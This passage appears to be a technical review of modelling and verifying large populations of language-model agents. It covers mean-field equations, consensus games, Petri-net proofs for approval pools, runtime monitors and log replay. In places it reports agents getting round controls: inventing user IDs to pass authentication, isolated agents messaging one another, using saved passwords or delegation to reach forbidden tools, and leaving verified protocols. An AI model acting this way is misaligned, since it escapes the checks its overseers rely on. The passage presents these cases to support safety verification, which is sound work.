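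In the two-state example, if the shared cause acted independently on five equal communities, the standard deviation in a very large population would be 4 points instead of 8.9. With 80 communities, it would be 1 point. Adding agents to existing communities would barely change either figure.

All five of Itkin's predictions held for consumption, which responded almost linearly to the signal, but two failed for the decision whether to work. Independent misreadings left an error of 0.018 that didn't shrink between 100 and 3,200 agents. Increasing the number of communities from 5 to 80 reduced the error by a factor of 1.93 instead of 4.

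Itkin traced both failures afterwards to curvature in the response. The average response to varied signals differs from the response to the average signal. In the two-state example, suppose half the agents start at rate 0.5 and half at rate 1.5. The average rate is still 1, but the proportion acting is

½ × (0.5/4.5 + 1.5/5.5) = 0.192,

not 0.2. This error of 0.8 points is the same for any N. Random variation is larger in small populations, and it falls to 0.8 points at around 2,400 agents. Beyond that, adding agents hardly improves the approximation. Itkin's formula puts this turning point at about 29 agents for the decision to work and 25,000 for consumption. A direct reading of the simulations gave about 140 for the decision to work, so the formula is only a rough guide.

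Itkin then repeated the test on 13 sets of decisions from models made by five developers. The central predictions, including the persistent error from shared misreadings, held for all but GPT-4o mini, where correcting for communities reduced the error by less than the preregistered factor of two. Itkin set the amount of shared misreading by hand, so the experiment shows how a given correlation would affect the fitted surrogates, but not how strongly the errors of running copies are correlated.

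Matching a published total is also weak evidence for a surrogate. EconAgent reproduces Okun's law, a negative relation between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin got −0.998 with households that decide whether to work by tossing a coin, because the simulation computes output almost directly from the number of people working. The relation between unemployment and inflation does depend on behaviour, but it also depends on N. One surrogate gave a correlation of −0.29 with 20 agents and −0.86 with 500, so a match at one size doesn't validate the surrogate at another.

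### Language-model groups that agree on a word

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, derive mean-field equations for agents playing a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five encounters, and each encounter has four possible outcomes, so its memory can be in

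1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

states. A counted net with a place for each state could have up to about 3 × 10^51 markings with just 24 agents. The mean-field approximation has 1,365 equations for any N.

Let x_k be the proportion of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i,j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. With a suitable unit of time,

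dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).

The first term removes agents from state k when they encounter another agent, and the double sum adds those that enter it. To obtain the probabilities, the researchers recorded how likely each language model was to choose each word in every memory state. They used GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and all agents in a group ran on the same model.

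The larger the group, the more often it settled on the same one of the two words. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 62.6 to 72.0, 98.1 and 100 per cent over four increasing group sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one word pair with Llama to around 10,000 for one with QwQ.

Group size could reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Evaluating a single agent, or a group of four, would not have revealed the reversal.

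The mean-field equations explain why large groups are predictable. For many word pairs, agreement on either word is stable, meaning that a population close to agreement moves towards it. The starting point then determines the outcome, and it is always the same because every agent starts with an empty memory. A few chance matches can switch a small group to the other word but not a very large one, so the equations give a single path. The equations also explain why large Llama groups never agreed on a word for two of the pairs. For one of these, "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable.

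Most of this evidence comes from simulations that use stored probabilities instead of running the language models. The simulations draw each agent's word independently, given its memory, so they satisfy the independence condition by construction. Flint and colleagues compared them with live models in three cases, using 20 or 50 live runs for each group size, and found close agreement. Live copies that shared a changing prompt or tool could still behave differently from the simulations.

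Large groups don't always agree more easily. Itkin examines an earlier consensus game by De Marzo, Castellano and García, in which each agent reads a list of everyone's opinions. If m is the majority's lead as a proportion of the population, an agent adopts the majority opinion with probability

½ × [1 + tanh(βm)],

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The population can reach consensus only if β > 1. For Llama 3 70B, De Marzo and colleagues found that β fell to 1 at about 50 agents, so larger groups failed to agree.

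This is the opposite of the trend in the naming game because the prompts differ. In the consensus game, the list in the prompt grows with N, and some models become worse at detecting a small majority in it. Itkin estimated that GPT-4o would lose consensus at about 900 agents, but β stopped falling with N when the prompt gave GPT-4o the totals. For Claude Opus 4.8, β did not fall with N. In the naming game, an agent sees at most five encounters however large the group is. Mean-field equations with fixed rates therefore suit the naming game, but in the consensus game the agent's template changes with N.

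### A test that found no mean-field regime

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a different kind of mean-field prediction against preregistered criteria. Twenty agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. An incentive payout rose gradually to a peak of 12g at position 12. A control bonus γ rewarded position 0, the intended target, and agents earned a little extra for sitting with their neighbours.

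The theory predicted that the population's average distance from the target would be proportional to

V × g / γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. A slightly larger control bonus should therefore bring the population slightly closer to the target. The prediction applies only while the agents remain spread out, and Qian required V to be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value for evenly scattered agents.

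None of the 72 runs met this requirement. The highest variance was 4.85 and the median was zero. When the control bonus exceeded the incentive's peak, all 20 agents were at the target in every measured round. When the incentive was much stronger, they gathered at or near its peak. Close to the boundary, the result could depend on chance. With γ = 6 and g = 0.7, seven runs ended near the incentive's peak and one near the target. Under the preregistered rules, the experiment was inconclusive about whether the law holds.

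Two earlier experiments in the same programme, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had also failed to produce the required conditions. In one, the effect of the incentives was too small to distinguish from noise. In the other, the agents stayed scattered and didn't respond. Qian concludes that no population tested supports smooth mean-field models, and that an intervention either moves the population to another outcome or does nothing.

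The second part of that conclusion rests partly on an exploratory comparison. From γ = 6 and g = 0.7, raising γ by 0.5 achieved nothing, while lowering g by 0.5 moved all eight runs to the target. But the first change was 8 per cent and the second 71 per cent, and only the second crossed the boundary γ = 12g. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the boundary matters than it is about which parameter is better to change.

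Qian also tested *clones*, two agents with the same model and identical information, in a betting market with a third agent. The clones' final wealth should have differed by at most 10 per cent of the average share in at least four of five runs. Two runs met this standard, two had gaps of 50 and 100 per cent, and one had no valid result. The agents often staked everything on one outcome, so one round of different bets could permanently ruin one of the clones.

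The failure is consistent with the clones having the same template. Interchangeable clones are equally likely to be the one that loses, but they need not fare equally in every run. Mean-field equations for a large market could include "ruined" as a state and track the proportion of agents in it, but with only three agents, one unlucky bet changes the whole market.

### Whether the results conflict

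| | Population | Claim tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues | Two to tens of thousands of simulated agents, from four language models | Large groups follow the mean-field equations | Supported, with live checks in three cases |
| Qian | 20 live Claude Opus 4.8 agents | The average responds smoothly to incentives and controls | No run met the conditions for the test |
| Itkin | Up to thousands of surrogates | The form of perception determines how the error changes with N | Mostly supported, but strong curvature broke two predictions |

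Qian's result is compatible with the naming game's, although Qian rejects a "mean-field" model and the naming game study confirms one. Qian did not vary N and so did not test the limit theorem. Qian's data contradict the further assumption that agents stay spread out and respond gradually. The naming game's equations predict that a population concentrates on one of two outcomes, much as Qian's did.

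The studies differ on whether chance matters. Chance determined the outcome in some of Qian's runs, while the largest groups in the naming game always reached the same outcome. Qian's population of 20 is small enough for both results to be correct. Repeating Qian's boundary cases with 200 and 2,000 agents would show whether chance stops mattering in larger populations. If it still mattered, a shared cause would be a plausible explanation.

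### Summarising a network by its degrees

The equations so far assume that any agent can meet any other. On a sparse network, each agent has only a few neighbours, and each neighbour can have a large effect on it. *Density evolution*, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes, tracks proportions on such a network. It represents the network's structure only by its *degrees*, the numbers of connections at each kind of node.

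Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, apply this approximation to agents that check a task together. The task consists of many yes-or-no subclaims, such as whether a step in a proof is valid. Each subclaim has one agent that examines it and either reports the truth or abstains. Verifiers test small groups of subclaims, and their results can help settle those on which agents abstained. Verifiers may also fail to answer, and messages may get lost, but no message is wrong.

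The calculation is short in a simple case. Suppose each subclaim belongs to three checks and each check covers three subclaims. The check reports whether the number of valid subclaims among the three is odd or even, so it can settle one subclaim if the other two are known. Let ε be the probability that an agent abstains, and let p be the proportion of messages from subclaims to checks that are still unresolved. If verifiers and messages never fail, a check is unable to help with probability

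h = 1 − (1 − p)²,

and after the next round the proportion of unresolved messages is

p′ = ε × h².

The exponent is 2 because a message to one check uses only the reports from the other two. If half of the agents abstain, p falls from 0.5 to 0.28, then 0.12, 0.02 and 0.001 over four rounds. The network eventually resolves almost everything if ε is below 27/32, or about 84 per cent. Above this threshold the process gets stuck, and with 90 per cent abstaining, about 85 per cent of subclaims remain unresolved however many rounds follow.

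More realistic verifiers check whether all the subclaims in a group are valid, as a software test does. If the group passes, every subclaim in it is settled as valid. If it fails, the faulty subclaim can be identified only if all the others are already known to be valid. Suppose that 90 per cent of subclaims are valid and that agents abstain on half of them. In the first round, a check of three subclaims settles a valid subclaim with probability 0.9², or 81 per cent, and a faulty one with probability 0.9² × 0.5², or about 20 per cent.

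Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that, for a fixed number of rounds, the actual proportion of unresolved subclaims converges to the prediction as the network grows. The proof uses random networks with a fixed limit on connections per node. Short cycles are rare in such networks, so the messages reaching a node come from almost separate parts of the network and are nearly independent. The proof's guarantee for finite networks is very loose, involving a factor of 3^23 (about 94 billion) for three connections per node and four rounds. Simulations agree with the prediction in far smaller networks than this guarantee would require.

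Node degrees alone do not predict the outcome if the network has many short cycles. For example, the subclaims could be divided into separate groups of three, with three checks per group that each cover all three subclaims. Every node still has three connections, so density evolution still predicts that the network resolves almost everything when half of the agents abstain. But the three checks in each group are redundant, so a subclaim remains unresolved if its own agent and at least one of the other two in the group abstain, which has probability 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent. Teams whose members check only one another can have this structure.

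A hub, such as an orchestrator connected to every worker, violates the fixed limit on connections because it gains connections as N grows. The method also excludes confident wrong answers and correlated failures, including failures shared by agents that run on the same language model. In the parity example, if an outage makes every agent abstain on half of the tasks and no agent abstains on the rest, the average abstention rate is 50 per cent, but the tasks hit by the outage stay unresolved.

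### Approximation is not proof

A mean-field solution can look healthy although the pool can deadlock. Take the variant in which each action needs two approvals and agents collect them one at a time. Suppose there are 10,000 agents and 7,000 approvals, agents request and finish at rate 1, and an agent that needs an approval gets one at rate 2.5c. The equations settle with these proportions:

- idle: 0.1
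- waiting: 0.4
- holding one approval: 0.4
- acting: 0.1

There are also 1,000 free approvals, and work never stops. But the pool has more agents than approvals, so it can deadlock, with 7,000 agents holding one approval each. This deadlock is also a solution of the equations, but it is unstable, so the slightest disturbance moves the proportions away from it.

Both results are correct. In a pool of 10,000 agents, reaching the deadlock would take an extremely unlikely series of events. A pool of ten agents with seven approvals has the same mean-field equations, because N doesn't appear in them, but it can deadlock in 14 firings.

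Kurtz's theorem also guarantees accuracy only up to a fixed time T. Any finite pool that keeps running under these rates will eventually deadlock with probability 1, because the deadlock is reachable from every marking, although the expected wait can grow exponentially with N. Errors may also accumulate before T. Itkin gives a bound for a surrogate that adds an error of up to 0.001 at each step. If each step shrinks the existing error by 10 per cent, the total never exceeds 0.01, but if each step enlarges it by 10 per cent, the bound passes 1 within 50 steps and is then uninformative, since a proportion cannot exceed 1.

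Failures that involve only a few agents also disappear from the approximation, because they barely change the proportions. If one compromised agent among 30,000 acts without approval, the proportion acting changes by about 0.003 percentage points. An operator can use the equations to decide how many approvals to provide, but proving that no agent acts without approval requires the invariant or an exhaustive search.

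## Checking the model against running AI agents

The invariant Acting ≤ K describes tokens in the net. If an agent can change a live system by a route the net leaves out, more than K agents can act at once even though the algebra is correct. A proof about the net therefore applies to running agents only if the net covers every step, channel and difference between agents that could affect the property.

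### Matching real steps to transitions

To link the net to the running system formally, an analyst needs a relation that pairs each real state, with all its files, messages and credentials, with a marking that describes it. Gu and Zhu prove that, under four assumptions, the system stays safe if its net does. Their proof starts from an initial marking that describes the initial state. Each real step then either fires a matching transition or, like an agent's private reasoning, leaves the marking unchanged, and the resulting marking describes the resulting state. If the net never reaches a forbidden marking, and every marking that describes an unsafe state is forbidden, the system never becomes unsafe.

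Gu and Zhu give examples to show that the proof needs all four assumptions. The last column adds similar failures in the approval pool.

| Assumption | Failure described by Gu and Zhu | Similar failure in the approval pool |
|---|---|---|
| The initial marking describes the initial state | The net starts with an approval that no human gave | The net starts with two approvals, but the server has three |
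| Every real step matches the right transition | The software treats deleting the production database as deleting a test copy | The server records *finish* when a job times out, but the job keeps running |
| Every unsafe state has a forbidden marking | The forbidden markings leave out a leaked credential | The analyst forbids a third acting agent, but not two agents editing the same file |
| Nothing important bypasses the model | An agent calls the deployment service directly, or nobody reports an incident that should stop releases | An agent changes the live system with a saved password |

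According to Gu and Zhu, the software that translates tool calls into transitions is the part most prone to error in practice.

The net also treats each firing as indivisible. Suppose one approval is free, and the server checks for it in one operation and records its use in another. Agents 4 and 7 can both pass the check before the server records either use, so both start on the same approval. To prevent this, Gu and Zhu require the software to handle actions and outside events one at a time, and to carry out each admitted action together with its firing.

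Even if the software chooses the right transition, the token may have the wrong colour. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A guard such as x ≠ y is therefore useful only if the identities come from software that authenticates the agents, not from the agents' own text.

The analyst must also know which transitions the software can stop. Gu and Zhu's release net models one agent that prepares a software update. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan in either order, and asks a human to review the result. If the reviewer approves, the agent can start the rollout. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and no update may go live during a freeze.

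In one version of this model, an update goes live as soon as the infrastructure completes the rollout. If the analyst assumes that software can block completion, there is a safe way to deploy. But real infrastructure may complete a rollout without the software being able to block it. In that case, no safe control scheme can allow any deployment, because an incident may occur just after the rollout starts. Gu and Zhu solve this by adding a separate publishing step that the software can block. The resulting net has 32 reachable markings, two of which are forbidden.

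They allow a tool call only if both the net and the controls computed from it permit the call. In a simulation with 10,000 runs per setting, this prevented every unauthorised deployment. A script proposed the actions, so the simulation does not measure how often a language model would attempt an unauthorised deployment.

### Finding every channel

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages during an evaluation in July 2026, so the actual topology differed from the intended one.

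An analyst can reduce this risk by deriving the links from what the software permits instead of what the designers intended. This means checking network rules, shared accounts and every resource that one agent can write to and another can read.

Different kinds of links also belong in the same model. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) point out that existing analyses treat two common protocols separately. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents delegate tasks to one another. Suppose agent A is not allowed to use a sensitive tool but agent B is. A can reach the tool by delegating a harmless-sounding task to B. Neither protocol's graph contains the whole route, because one link is a delegation and the other is a tool call.

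Allegrini and colleagues therefore combine both protocols in a model of a *host agent*, which receives a user's request, divides it into subtasks and assigns them to agents or tools. A second model follows each subtask from its creation to its completion or failure. They state 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the subtasks, in temporal logic. The first property is

AG(request → AF response),

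where AG means "in every reachable state" and AF means "eventually, on every run from there". Two agents that can pass a task back and forth forever may violate it. Starvation in the approval pool violates the same kind of property.

The framework gives analysts a list of properties to check, along with the states needed to express them. Allegrini and colleagues do not list a verified agent system among their contributions.

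### One template for agents with different memories

Copies of an agent start with the same design but accumulate different conversations, files and experiences. They can still share a template if these differences affect only which of the permitted moves an agent chooses. For example, if agent 4 waits because it remembers a failed job, while agent 7 goes ahead, the template covers both as long as it allows both moves. Agents that share a template may still fare differently, as Qian's betting market showed.

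A single template is no longer enough if memory changes which moves are possible. An agent that has kept a password from an earlier job may be able to act without an approval, so the modeller needs to record who has the password, for example in the agent's colour. Gu and Zhu similarly keep facts that affect permissions as tokens in the net and leave remembered text outside it.

Forgetting can also give an agent a new move. When a conversation gets too long, the surrounding software may shorten it, and the agent may forget that it already holds an approval. Suppose agent 7 makes a second request while acting, and the server accepts it. The template has no such move, so the modeller has to add a transition, *ask again*, which leaves x in Acting and also puts x into Waiting.

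This breaks the coloured pool's invariant that Idle, Waiting and Acting sum to the set of all agents, because agent 7 can now be in two places at once. The other invariant, Acting + Approvals = K, still holds because *ask again* changes neither place. At most K jobs can still be in progress, but one agent may be responsible for several of them. If the server refuses requests from agents that already hold an approval, the original template is correct.

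The same reasoning applies to upgrades. If an organisation gives half of its agents a new language model, it can keep the template as long as the software permits the same moves, but it will probably need to measure any probabilities again.

### Allowing choices that agents rarely make

A model that includes only the choices agents have made in the logs can miss rare choices that would occur often in a large population. Suppose agents could skip a required test, but none did in 1,000 logged opportunities. Even if those opportunities were independent and typical, the logs are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a skip rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. If 30,000 agents each have one opportunity a day, that could mean up to about 90 skipped tests a day. A changed prompt or a malicious instruction could also raise the rate without warning.

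If the net simply allows the agent to skip the test, a proof that no untested update goes live does not depend on this estimate.

Gu and Zhu use probabilities while keeping this advantage. They first compute which actions are safe whatever the agent proposes. They then use estimates of the agent's behaviour to refuse some safe actions that would lead it into situations where it would repeatedly propose forbidden ones. In a small example with two routes to a goal, badly wrong estimates raise the expected number of calls to the language model from 2 to 100, but the system remains safe.

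In *Game Petri Nets*, Zhu (2026) makes a similar separation for agents with conflicting interests. Some places in a coloured net contain games. The players' choices and the outcome of each game determine which tokens it produces, and those tokens determine which games can follow. A guard on a transition can make a marking unreachable under every permitted strategy, whereas rewards and penalties can only make players less inclined to reach it. In an example of a computer intrusion, decoys make the attack less valuable to the attacker but leave its target reachable.

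Estimated probabilities suit warnings better than proofs. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, a program that learns a Markov chain from earlier runs of an agent. In tests on autonomous driving, it raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. It needs earlier runs from the same domain, and its evaluation covered only driving and household agents.

Allowing every choice in the net is cautious when checking safety properties, because extra moves can only give the net more ways to fail. But a proof that a system never gets stuck may depend on a move that real agents never make. In the variant where agents collect two approvals one at a time, adding *release* removes the deadlock from the net, but the real pool can still stop if agents never return an approval early. The analyst can rely on *release* only if something makes it happen, such as a timeout on the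 server.

### Dealing with false alarms

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) represents agents' choices as explicit "either/or" steps. A model checker explores every branch, even if a particular language model would nearly always take the same one. In one such step, a reviewer either approves a document or asks for changes. A liveness check would report that the reviewer can ask for changes forever, although this may be legitimate. *TraceFix* therefore checks only safety properties, including freedom from deadlock.

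An engineer judging a suspicious run can look for what would stop it in the real system. If a server would refuse one of the steps, the net is missing a guard, and adding it removes the false alarm. If only a sentence in the prompt would stop the run, the run should stay in the model. The engineer can also try to reproduce the run in a test environment. Reproducing it proves that the problem is real, but a failed attempt does not rule the problem out, because the agents may choose differently next time.

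### When agents leave a verified protocol

Xia and colleagues also measured how running agents behaved after a model checker had approved their protocol. The 48 tasks ranged from writing a survey paper to running a pharmaceutical laboratory. Each task had three to seven agents that shared locks and, in most tasks, exchanged messages. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a protocol for each task. The model checker TLC then searched the protocol's state space and returned any counterexample to the language model for repair. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt, and the others needed at most four repairs.

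Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In a recurring pattern, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages. If another agent's tool then failed and that agent had to resend its message, the coordinator was no longer running to receive it. A test without a tool failure would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers then had GPT-5 mini and the weaker GPT-5 nano carry out the tasks in simulated environments. In some runs, a monitor rejected any attempt to use a channel or lock that the protocol did not include. Every protocol had passed the deadlock check, but 8.8 per cent of the monitored GPT-5 mini runs still ended in deadlock or *livelock*, where agents stay busy without making progress.

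The checker had verified the order of steps, but the agents' only instruction to follow that order was in the prompt. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that departed from it. The deadlocked runs broke the condition that every real step must match a transition in the model. The monitor blocked many other departures. It rejected 1,354 attempts in 432 runs with GPT-5 mini, about three per run, and 2,350 with GPT-5 nano, about five per run.

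Checking the protocol was still useful. Across 15 tasks using the same monitor, the rate of deadlock or livelock was 14.1 per cent for protocols that had passed the check and 31.1 per cent for versions that had not.

Stricter enforcement brought the agents closer to the model but made them less successful. When a mediator handled every lock and message for them, the rate of deadlock or livelock with GPT-5 mini fell to 4.5 per cent, but only 44.7 per cent of runs met all their objectives, compared with 81.5 per cent under the monitor. According to Xia and colleagues, the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. An organisation that plans to enforce a model this strictly should include such failures in the model.

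The checker's limits can also make the model differ from the running system. By default, TLC allowed at most three messages in each channel and reported any run that would exceed the limit, so the limit did not silently hide behaviour. But five repair attempts followed searches that had run out of time. Xia and colleagues resolved these timeouts by lowering the limit or simplifying how agents retried failed steps, while the running simulation kept its original retry rules, so the proof covered a simpler system than the one that ran. On one task where the check had timed out, the verified protocol performed no better than the unverified one.

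### How many agents published proofs cover

The largest populations in these studies come from performance measurements. *Beyond Prompt Chaining* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) presents TB-CSPN, a system for processing financial news. A language model labels each item with topics and scores, and a coloured net with fixed rules determines what happens next. For example, a rule may issue an instruction if any topic scores above 0.85.

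TB-CSPN processed 199.5 items a minute, compared with 74.8 for a pipeline built with the LangGraph framework. The paper reports this as both 62.5 per cent faster processing and 167 per cent higher throughput, two measures of the same difference. TB-CSPN also made one language model call per item instead of three, because rules replaced the model in two of the three steps. Using rules for those steps in LangGraph would presumably save the same calls.

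The experiments with 10 to 100 agents used about 21 MB of memory at both ends of that range. *Beyond Prompt Chaining* presents this as evidence that the architecture avoids state explosion. However, a running net has to store only its current marking, whereas a proof has to cover every reachable marking. For the approval pool with 100 agents and two approvals, the current marking fits in fewer than 100 bytes, but about 1.6 × 10^33 markings are reachable. The paper describes its net as verifiable but reports no verification result.

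TB-CSPN is easier to verify because one of its engines executes the coloured net directly, so the coordination steps should match the net's transitions by construction. Topic scores are real numbers, but if a rule's only threshold is 0.85, a checker needs just two colours per topic, one for scores above the threshold and one for all others.

| Work | What the model covers | Agents | What was proved | What was measured or illustrated |
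|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Zhu | A software release with tests, review and freezes | 1 | The computed controls prevent publication during a freeze | Scripted proposals, without a language model |
| Xia and colleagues | Messages and locks in 48 tasks | 3 to 7 | No deadlock and no shared use of a lock, within set bounds | Completion and deadlock in 3,456 runs |
| *Beyond Prompt Chaining* | Coordination of a news pipeline | 10 to 100 | No result reported | Speed, model calls and memory |
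| Allegrini and colleagues | A host agent and its subtasks | No fixed number | The work states 30 properties to check | A financial planner serves as an example |
| Zhu | Linked games between agents | Players with different roles | General limits that hold for every permitted strategy | A maintenance workflow and an intrusion |

None of these works reports verifying a large population of identical language-model agents. The closest case is a task by Xia and colleagues, with about 867,000 states, in which seven agents play the dining philosophers. The agents have the same role, but the protocol gives each its own process, as the replicated net does. The protocol also makes them take forks in a fixed order, so they are not fully interchangeable.

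The other results suggest that this approach would soon reach its limit. In a task about a shared codebase, going from three agents and three locks to seven of each increased the state space from 525 to about 2.1 million states, or almost eightfold for each agent and lock added. At that rate, 20 agents and 20 locks would produce about 10^18 states. The anonymous pool avoids this growth because only the totals matter, but a language-model system would benefit only if it met the same conditions.

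Similarly, the verified systems covered in the review by Dantas and colleagues handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the included studies demonstrates model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems that the review compares in detail, only AgentProof even partly addresses problems between agents. It can check a workflow graph of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but it needs the whole graph in advance, so it does not cover agents that decide during a run which other agents to involve.

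### Replaying logs against the net

Comparing a running system's logs with the model can show where the model is wrong. *Process mining*, the study of processes through their event logs, has a simple test for this. A program starts from the net's initial marking and fires the transition that corresponds to each logged event. If a required token is missing, the program adds it, counts it as missing and continues. At the end, it counts any tokens beyond those in the expected final marking.

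Let p be the number of tokens produced, c the number consumed, m the number missing and r the number left over. The initial tokens count as produced and the expected final ones as consumed. A common measure of *fitness* is

½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p),

which equals 1 if the log fits the net perfectly.

Suppose the pool has two approvals and the log for agent 7 reads *request*, *start*, *finish*, *start*, *finish*. Waiting has no token for the second *start*, because agent 7 has made no new request, so m = 1. Idle ends with two tokens for agent 7 instead of one, so r = 1. The replay produces ten tokens and consumes ten, so the fitness is 0.9.

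For a safety proof, a single misfit matters more than the average fitness. If an agent acts without a request once in a million jobs, the fitness is very close to 1, but a proof that agents never do this does not apply to the system. Every missing token therefore needs an explanation. Leftover tokens are often less worrying, since the log may only have ended before a job did.

Replaying logs on the coloured net can reveal errors that the counted net misses. Suppose agent 4 makes a request, and agent 7, which has made none, starts and finishes a job. In the counted net, agent 7's *start* uses the waiting token from agent 4's request, so every event fits. The coloured net shows that agent 7 had no request and that agent 4 is still waiting. An analyst can use the counted net to prove a limit but should replay the logs on the coloured one.

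Some apparent mismatches with the model come from errors in the log. If two servers' clocks differ slightly, the log may show agent 7 taking the last approval before agent 3 has returned it. Ordering events by sequence numbers from the approval server avoids this.

A more serious problem is that a log omits events that never reach the logging software. For example, an agent that bypasses the approval server leaves no trace in that server's log. The analyst should therefore compare the log with an independent record from the system that the agents change. If that system recorded 1,012 changes but the approval server recorded 1,000 starts, and each start permits one change, at least 12 changes happened without approval.

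### Testing the parts that logs do not reach

Logs from normal operation may cover only a small part of the net. In a pool with plenty of approvals, for instance, agents may rarely compete for the last one. Engineers can use the model to find such gaps and design tests for them.

The compact form makes testing much less work. For the ten-agent pool, a test team can put the real software into each of the symbolic graph's 30 situations and try each of its 65 moves. The team should also try moves that the net forbids, such as starting a third job when both approvals are in use. If the software allows one of them, the net is missing a transition.

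But these tests assume that the agents are interchangeable. In the earlier example where only agent 7 fails to return its approvals, a team could cover all 65 arrows using other agents for every *finish* and never notice the fault. To catch it, the team also has to test each of the 30 transitions in the replicated net, three for each agent, which is still far fewer than the number of markings.

A net can also fit a log perfectly without being a useful model. If every transition can always fire, the net fits any log, but it produces so many false alarms that an analyst can prove very little with it. Moves that the net allows but that never appear in the log are therefore worth investigating, though an analyst should remove them only after finding the mechanism that prevents them.

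### Turning learned behaviour into rules

If false alarms make the permissive net too hard to use, an analyst may want a more precise description of how agents choose. *Policy distillation* trains a simpler model to imitate an agent's decisions. The simpler model can be a decision tree, which is a series of questions that leads to an action. Each path through the tree can become a guard in the net. For example, one path might be "If the job changes a live system and the agent has no open request, request approval."

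The tree's *fidelity* is the proportion of test situations in which it chooses the same action as the agent. Suppose it is 98 per cent for each of two agents. Even if their errors never coincide, both trees are right in at least

100 − 2 − 2 = 96 per cent

of joint situations. The same reasoning guarantees only 80 per cent for ten agents and nothing at all for 50. Errors also accumulate over time. If a single agent makes 100 decisions with independent errors, the tree matches all of them in only about 13 per cent of runs.

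A proof that the tree has some property therefore does not prove that the agent has it. The fidelity figure also depends on the test situations, which may include few of the rare ones where failures occur. Itkin's surrogates have the same limitation when they represent language-model agents.

Engineers can still use the tree to rank counterexamples from the permissive net. If a counterexample requires a choice the tree never makes, they can give it lower priority, but they should test the real agent in that situation before dismissing it.

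To prove that the running system is safe, the organisation can let the tree make the decisions, or have software block any action the tree would not choose. The verified rules then limit what the system does, so low fidelity makes the agents less useful but does not invalidate the safety proof. Blocked agents may still get stuck, so the analyst has to check separately that they can finish their work.
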